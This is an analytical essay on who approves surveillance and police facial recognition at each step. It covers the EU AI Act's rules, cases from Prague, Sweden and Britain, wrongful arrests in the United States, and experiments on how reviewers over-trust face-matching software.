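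Parliamentary committees seldom examine individual warrants, but they can question the people who signed them once someone else has found a problem. In June 2020 Rod Rosenstein, a former deputy attorney general, told a Senate committee that he would not have signed the last application to monitor Carter Page if he had known about its flaws. At the hearing a named approver answered questions in public, as Congress had wanted in 1968. But the hearing came only after the inspector general had spent many months uncovering the errors, and Rosenstein largely answered that others had failed to tell him the facts. Committees are weaker when the executive keeps the facts from the public, as it did with the surveillance court's ruling of March 2026.

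Disciplining individual officers works best against deliberate wrongdoing. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email during preparation of that application so that it stated Page had not been a CIA source. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received a year's probation. Investigators could prove what he had done because the original email survived, which is another reason to keep every version of an AI-drafted application.

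It is harder to discipline someone who honestly trusted a machine too much. An agency that punishes approvers whenever a case turns out badly will teach them to refuse sound requests, or to collect more signatures to protect themselves. It would be fairer to punish an approver for not making a specific check, such as opening the record behind Marsh's supposed conviction, because she controls whether she makes the check and an inspector can see from the log whether she did.

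Marsh himself has more reason than any of these people to challenge a bad approval. Among the systems that keep such surveillance secret, Germany's gives him the best chance to do so, because its intelligence services must generally tell people after monitoring their communications. They may wait if notice would endanger the surveillance's purpose, but they need an independent commission's agreement to wait longer than twelve months. British agencies could fairly object that a letter to Marsh might warn the smuggling ring. That is a reason to delay the letter until the investigation is over, and to have someone outside the agency decide how long to delay it. The letter should also disclose that a model had ranked him, because otherwise he would not know to ask how it worked.

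## Facial recognition: approval from search to arrest

Facial recognition cases provide unusually good records of where human checks worked and where they failed, because a search can end in an arrest. A phone tap like Peter Marsh's may stay secret forever, but people know when they have been arrested, and if the police have the wrong person, a lawsuit may reveal who approved each step.

Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two faces' lists are. In a live system, cameras scan passers-by, and the software alerts officers when someone's similarity to a face on a watchlist passes a set threshold. In a retrospective search, an examiner submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and gets a ranked list of possible matches from a database such as driving licence photos. Someone can refuse approval at four points: when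 police deploy the cameras or run the search, when they compile the watchlist, when they accept a match, and when they stop or arrest the person.

### The EU's rule on live cameras

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally forbids police from using faces or other biometric features to identify people in public places in real time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

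A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Each use then needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified emergency, the police can start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours, according to the text of the article reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and all results and outputs. The article sets no deadline for the decision, whereas a British judicial commissioner must decide on an urgent warrant within three working days.

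The Czech Republic seems to have been the first country to test the rule in court. Police had used live face recognition at Prague's main airport since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* explains that the system now needed a court's explicit approval. The High Court in Prague gave that approval at the end of 2025.

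danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* reports the court's reasons. The court found that airports attract crime, that ordinary cameras and border checks could not identify people as quickly, and that the facial recognition cameras would cover only busy points and not resting or shopping areas. It also gave weight to the human check on every match. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) adds that the permit can last up to 12 months and that police must verify a match further before relying on it.

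This looks much more like system approval than case approval. The judge authorised a place, a period and a set of purposes, while the police manage the database of wanted and missing people. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the act's preamble, calls for an "express and specific authorisation" for each use, and Article 5 allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. In EDRi's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* (2024), the Czech group Iuridicum Remedium had objected that the government's bill would let a court approve whole predefined groups. Iuridicum Remedium seems to have the better reading. Asking a judge about every missing child would be slow, but the act already has an emergency procedure for that.

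Sweden has stayed closer to the text. Its law on real-time facial recognition took effect on 1 July 2026, and police planned to use the technology in Malmö that autumn (Gräsberg 2026, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). Police must be looking for a particular person, and the search must be "absolutely necessary". They should normally have exhausted other methods first, unless those would be hopeless or take unreasonable effort.

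In Sweden, who approves police use of real-time facial recognition depends on the purpose (Justitieutskottet's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). A court must approve its use to investigate or prosecute a crime, and a prosecutor must approve its use to prevent a crime or find a convicted person. The EU's Court of Justice has rejected approval by a prosecutor whose own office was running the investigation. Sweden's division of approvals may avoid that problem because its prosecutors do no intelligence work.

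The Swedish government decided against having a public advocate argue the other side in court, reasoning that the software only processes existing camera footage and so intrudes less than secret surveillance. That argument is weak because footage of a crowd reveals little about most people in it until software can identify them, and the software has to scan everyone in view to find one person.

The law is less settled in Germany. In July 2026 its parliament approved live face recognition for the federal police in emergencies, but too few members were present for a final decision, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. The bill also needed approval from the Federal Council, which represents the states. In Frankfurt, where local police already use live recognition, a civil liberties group has sued. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's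 *Klagebegruendung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026) complains, among other things, that no binding rule sets the minimum similarity for a match. This threshold largely determines how many innocent people the system flags.

In March 2025, by contrast, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. The act's list includes no offences this minor, so such a use could be lawful only if the system was not "live". Even for serious crimes, the exception for suspects depends on national penalties. Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, points out that the same use could therefore be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

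The act also excludes AI that a state uses exclusively for national security, defence or the military. An intelligence service that scans a square for spies therefore needs no authorisation under Article 5, although national law may require one. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation that found France had led the campaign for such exemptions, with support from countries including Italy, Hungary and Sweden. Critics fear that police could use the exclusion to scan protests. It should not cover a system that also looks for thieves, because such a system is not used exclusively for national security. It is hard to count how often states rely on the exclusion, because the act does not require them to report it. Denmark does not need the exclusion for police work, because its opt-out from EU justice policy frees it from the act's rules on police face recognition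 (DATUREX).

### Recorded footage and the second pair of eyes

The rule for searching recorded footage is looser. Under Article 26, police who use face recognition for the targeted search of a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. Authorisation can come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the authority refuses, police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must record every use in the case file, and may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output. The full text is in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

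The exception is large. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop camera in Lyon films a thief and the police search a photo database to identify him, the exception seems to cover that search. They would need authorisation to then trace him through a week of railway station footage.

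This order is defensible because a week of someone's movements reveals far more than a name does. But the rule protects privacy better than it protects people from mistaken identity. If the first search identifies the wrong man, the police can start investigating him without anyone outside the force reviewing the match.

The act's other safeguard applies after a match. Article 14 requires at least two competent, trained and authorised people to verify and confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. However, the European Commission's *Article 14* allows national or EU law to set this requirement aside for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Some flexibility makes sense, because a border post with one officer on duty would struggle to comply. But the exemption covers the authorities that can detain someone because of a match.

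Neither safeguard applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start date to the availability of technical standards, but the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set later fixed dates.

| Rule | When police must follow it |
|---|---|
| Ban on live identification, and authorisation for the exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 |
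| Authorisation for searches of recorded footage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Confirmation of a match by two people | From 2 December 2027 |
| The last two rules, for systems already in use by then | By 2 August 2030, or from December 2027 if the design changes significantly |

A police force that installs a system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. Meanwhile, the EU's police data directive still applies and allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. Countries can also act sooner. In 2025, Sweden's government published a proposal for a permit process covering searches of recorded footage (Regeringen's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025)).

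### Britain after *Bridges*

Under guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, a superintendent or more senior officer decides whether to use live facial recognition. An inspector can decide in urgent cases. The authorising officer approves the place, the purpose and the watchlist's make-up for one deployment, and that approval covers everyone who walks past the cameras.

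The guidance followed a court ruling against South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued the force over cameras he had passed while shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, and it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

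The force had relied partly on its human check, which required an officer to agree with an alert before anyone acted on it. A lower court had accepted this, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because public bodies must investigate possible discrimination themselves, and reviewing individual matches does not fulfil that duty. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

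That reasoning holds even for an officer who never makes a mistake. She sees only the people the software flags. If it wrongly flags black passers-by ten times as often as white ones, she can dismiss every false alert and still not know the error rate for either group, because she doesn't know how many people in each group walked past without being flagged. Measuring those rates requires a test of the whole system.

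The Metropolitan Police in London has since published figures for the year to September 2025, during which it made 203 deployments, scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts. Officers made 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts, about 0.5% of the total, and reported that none led to an arrest. These results are very good by the standard of most police technology.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten is a small sample, but even if 40% of the passers-by had been black, eight or more would be flagged by chance only about 1% of the time. Biased software is one possible cause, and the makeup of the watchlist is another. If a watchlist contains many young black men, a young black man who walks past has more faces he could be mistaken for. The officer who approves the watchlist therefore affects who gets stopped by mistake.

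She can hardly review the watchlist person by person. The watchlists in *Bridges* had 400 to 800 people, while the Met's have grown to more than 15,000. At one minute per person, reviewing 15,000 people would take 250 hours for a deployment that lasts an afternoon.

A false alert can also lead to more than a brief stop. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after the system wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. He showed them identification, but they kept him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a case that the High Court heard in January 2026. They argued that the Met's policy still leaves officers too much choice over where to use the cameras, which was one of the faults the court found in *Bridges*.

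British police also search recorded images, and the choice of threshold for a possible match has caused problems. Tests published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the software that searches the Police National Database returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce this bias but soon reversed the decision. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. No outside approver reviewed the change, although it affected every search in the country.

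In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. In its defence, the force said that the investigating officer had personally compared the images after the software suggested Choudhury, but that comparison seems to have been the check that failed.

When the Home Office opened a consultation on new legislation in December 2025, no statute dealt specifically with police facial recognition. The Home Office asked, among other things, whether police should sometimes need permission from an independent body. The consultation closed in February 2026. By then the government had announced that it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50, although it had not settled who should approve the technology's use.

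### How innocent people were arrested in the United States

The best-documented American case is that of Robert Williams. In October 2018 a thief stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police arrested Williams for the theft in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He had not been near the shop. His lawsuit made it possible to trace the decision to arrest him from one person to the next.

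| Who decided | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | A blurry still from the shop's video and 243 candidates from the software | Chose Williams, whom the software had ranked ninth |
| Detroit detective | The examiner's report | Put Williams's old licence photo in a lineup of six |
| Security contractor | The shop's video; she had not seen the theft | Picked Williams |
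| Prosecutor and magistrate | The detective's written request | Approved the arrest warrant |

The examiner rejected eight people the machine had ranked higher than her match, so she did not simply copy its top result. She wrote in her report that the match was only a lead and did not give probable cause for an arrest. The detective then needed a second piece of evidence, and the lineup seemed to provide one.

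The lineup repeated the evidence from the facial recognition search. The software picks out people who look like the thief, so a witness asked which of six men looks most like him will probably choose the man the software found. The search covered about 49 million photos. If only one in a million looked enough like the thief to fool a witness, about 49 would, and the thief might not be among them. The lineup was weaker still because the contractor, like the examiner, had only watched the video. According to Williams's lawyers, the warrant request did not make this clear, so the magistrate could easily believe that an eyewitness had identified him.

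A Louisiana magistrate had even less information in 2022. A Jefferson Parish detective used a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches faces collected from the internet, to get an arrest warrant for Randal Reid. The detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Police in Georgia arrested Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, and he spent six days in jail. The detective withdrew the warrant after Reid's lawyer sent pictures showing a mole on Reid's face.

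In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams despite having a description that should have stopped them. A woman had described the suspect as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. Facial recognition software suggested Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds, and the woman picked him from a set of photos. His phone's location later supported his account that he had been miles away. He spent more than two days in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

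The longest detention among these cases also began in 2025, when officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Software had matched her to a woman on video, and a Fargo detective wrote that her facial features, body type and hair fitted the suspect's. Lipps spent more than five months in custody before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

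*Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, examined eight known wrongful arrests and found that police had not checked the suspect's alibi in six of them. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified by software without independent evidence against them. Some of those people may have been guilty, but checking a match after an arrest is a poor substitute for checking it beforehand.

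### Detroit's rules

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police there may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They may not put a person in a lineup because of a match unless independent, reliable evidence links that person to the crime. The department must train its officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

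The lineup rule is the most valuable part because it requires a different kind of evidence. For example, a detective might show that the suspect's phone was near the shop or that he later sold one of the watches. Another reviewer would not have helped much in Williams's case, since three people had already agreed with the examiner.

Detroit had tried adding reviewers as well. In February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking by a woman who did not look pregnant. A facial recognition match had led to an old photo of Woodruff, which the victim picked from a lineup. That August the police chief announced that two captains would have to review warrant requests in all facial recognition cases. Such a review could have stopped Woodruff's arrest if a captain had asked whether the carjacker was pregnant, but not if the captains had only checked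 that the file contained a match and a lineup.

Under these rules, a detective with a good match and no other evidence may have to let a thief go. That seems acceptable for stolen watches but would be harder to accept for a murder. Even then, police can still use the match to decide whom to investigate.

### Mobile Fortify

Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and border agents in the United States have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photos and returns a name and other details. The agent needs no warrant or supervisor's approval for each scan. According to a government document obtained by 404 Media in 2025, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Illinois alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit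 that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

Officials have described the app's results differently. Froude notes that the Department of Homeland Security says the app can "determine or verify" identity, and the department defends its tools by saying that a human reviews their output. But in October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an agent could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

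At best, a match shows that two photos are of the same person. Whether that person may stay in the country depends on records that can be wrong or out of date, for instance if the person has since become a citizen. The match itself may also be wrong. In an Oregon case that 404 Media reported in January 2026, agents scanned a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

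If Thompson's account is right, the policy defeats the purpose of human review, because it allows an agent to ignore a birth certificate, the kind of independent evidence that lets an agent catch the machine's error.

### What experiments show about reviewing faces

People are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they expect to be. In the classic test, reported in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues used a system that checked Australian passport applications for fraud by comparing the applicant's photo with a database and returning the most similar faces. Participants decided whether any of these faces was the applicant's. They were wrong more than half the time with adults and more than 60% of the time with children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners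 did about 20 percentage points better, which suggests that training and selection help more than practice alone.

The software has improved a lot since 2015, and that changes the reviewer's task. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested experts and several algorithms on difficult pairs of photos. The best algorithm was about as good as the best human experts. Combining its score with one examiner's judgement worked better than combining two examiners' judgements. This is a mild argument against relying on the EU's second reviewer. But the researchers combined judgements made separately by people and software, while police reviewers usually know that the software has suggested a match before they look.

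In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock studied the more realistic arrangement in which people see the software's answer and then decide for themselves whether two photos match. Participants did better than they had without help but worse than the software alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers. They also often accepted its mistakes, even when the researchers made the software fail only on easy pairs, which unaided people got right more than 89% of the time.

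Other information in the file can have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment, 149 people acting as facial examiners compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates. The researchers assigned confidence scores to the candidates at random, yet people tended to think the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit. They did the same with candidates whom randomly assigned notes linked to similar past crimes. Because the scores and notes changed how similar the faces seemed, telling a reviewer to ignore such information may not be enough.

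A detective might take more care than people in an experiment, but the American cases suggest that lack of care is not the main problem. If the software finds someone who looks very like the thief, a careful reviewer may be even more convinced that it is the same person. The two reviewers the EU will require would be more useful if neither had seen the score or the other's answer, but the resemblance could still mislead both, since they would be comparing the same two faces.

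### Which approval point caught the errors

In London, the threshold probably prevented far more false alerts than any person caught. Senior officers choose it when they approve the system, and a lower setting would have flagged many more of the 3.1 million faces. After that, the useful check was the street stop, where an officer can ask someone's name, look at his documents and compare him with the watchlist photo. By the Met's count, this was enough to prevent an arrest in all ten cases, though Thompson's experience the year before shows that an officer may be slow to believe the documents.

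The judge in Prague and the superintendent in London approve deployments before any match exists, so their approval cannot catch a wrong match. They can still reduce the number of errors by requiring a tested threshold and a short watchlist. A judge who approves a system for a year without asking about either gives up most of that influence.

In the American cases, witnesses at the lineup mostly picked the person the software had already matched, and magistrates then approved warrants based on that identification. The magistrates had no photo to compare and often did not know that software was involved. Information that the software did not have, such as bank records, a phone's location or a mole on the skin, finally cleared people. Usually a defence lawyer produced it after the arrest.

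These cases make human review look less reliable than it is, because they became known only after every check missed the error. When an examiner rejects every candidate on a list, no lawsuit follows, and police rarely publish how often this happens, so the share of bad matches that examiners stop is unknown. In the known cases, the question that most often went unasked was where the person was when the crime took place. A supervisor or magistrate could ask this in every case without knowing anything about software.
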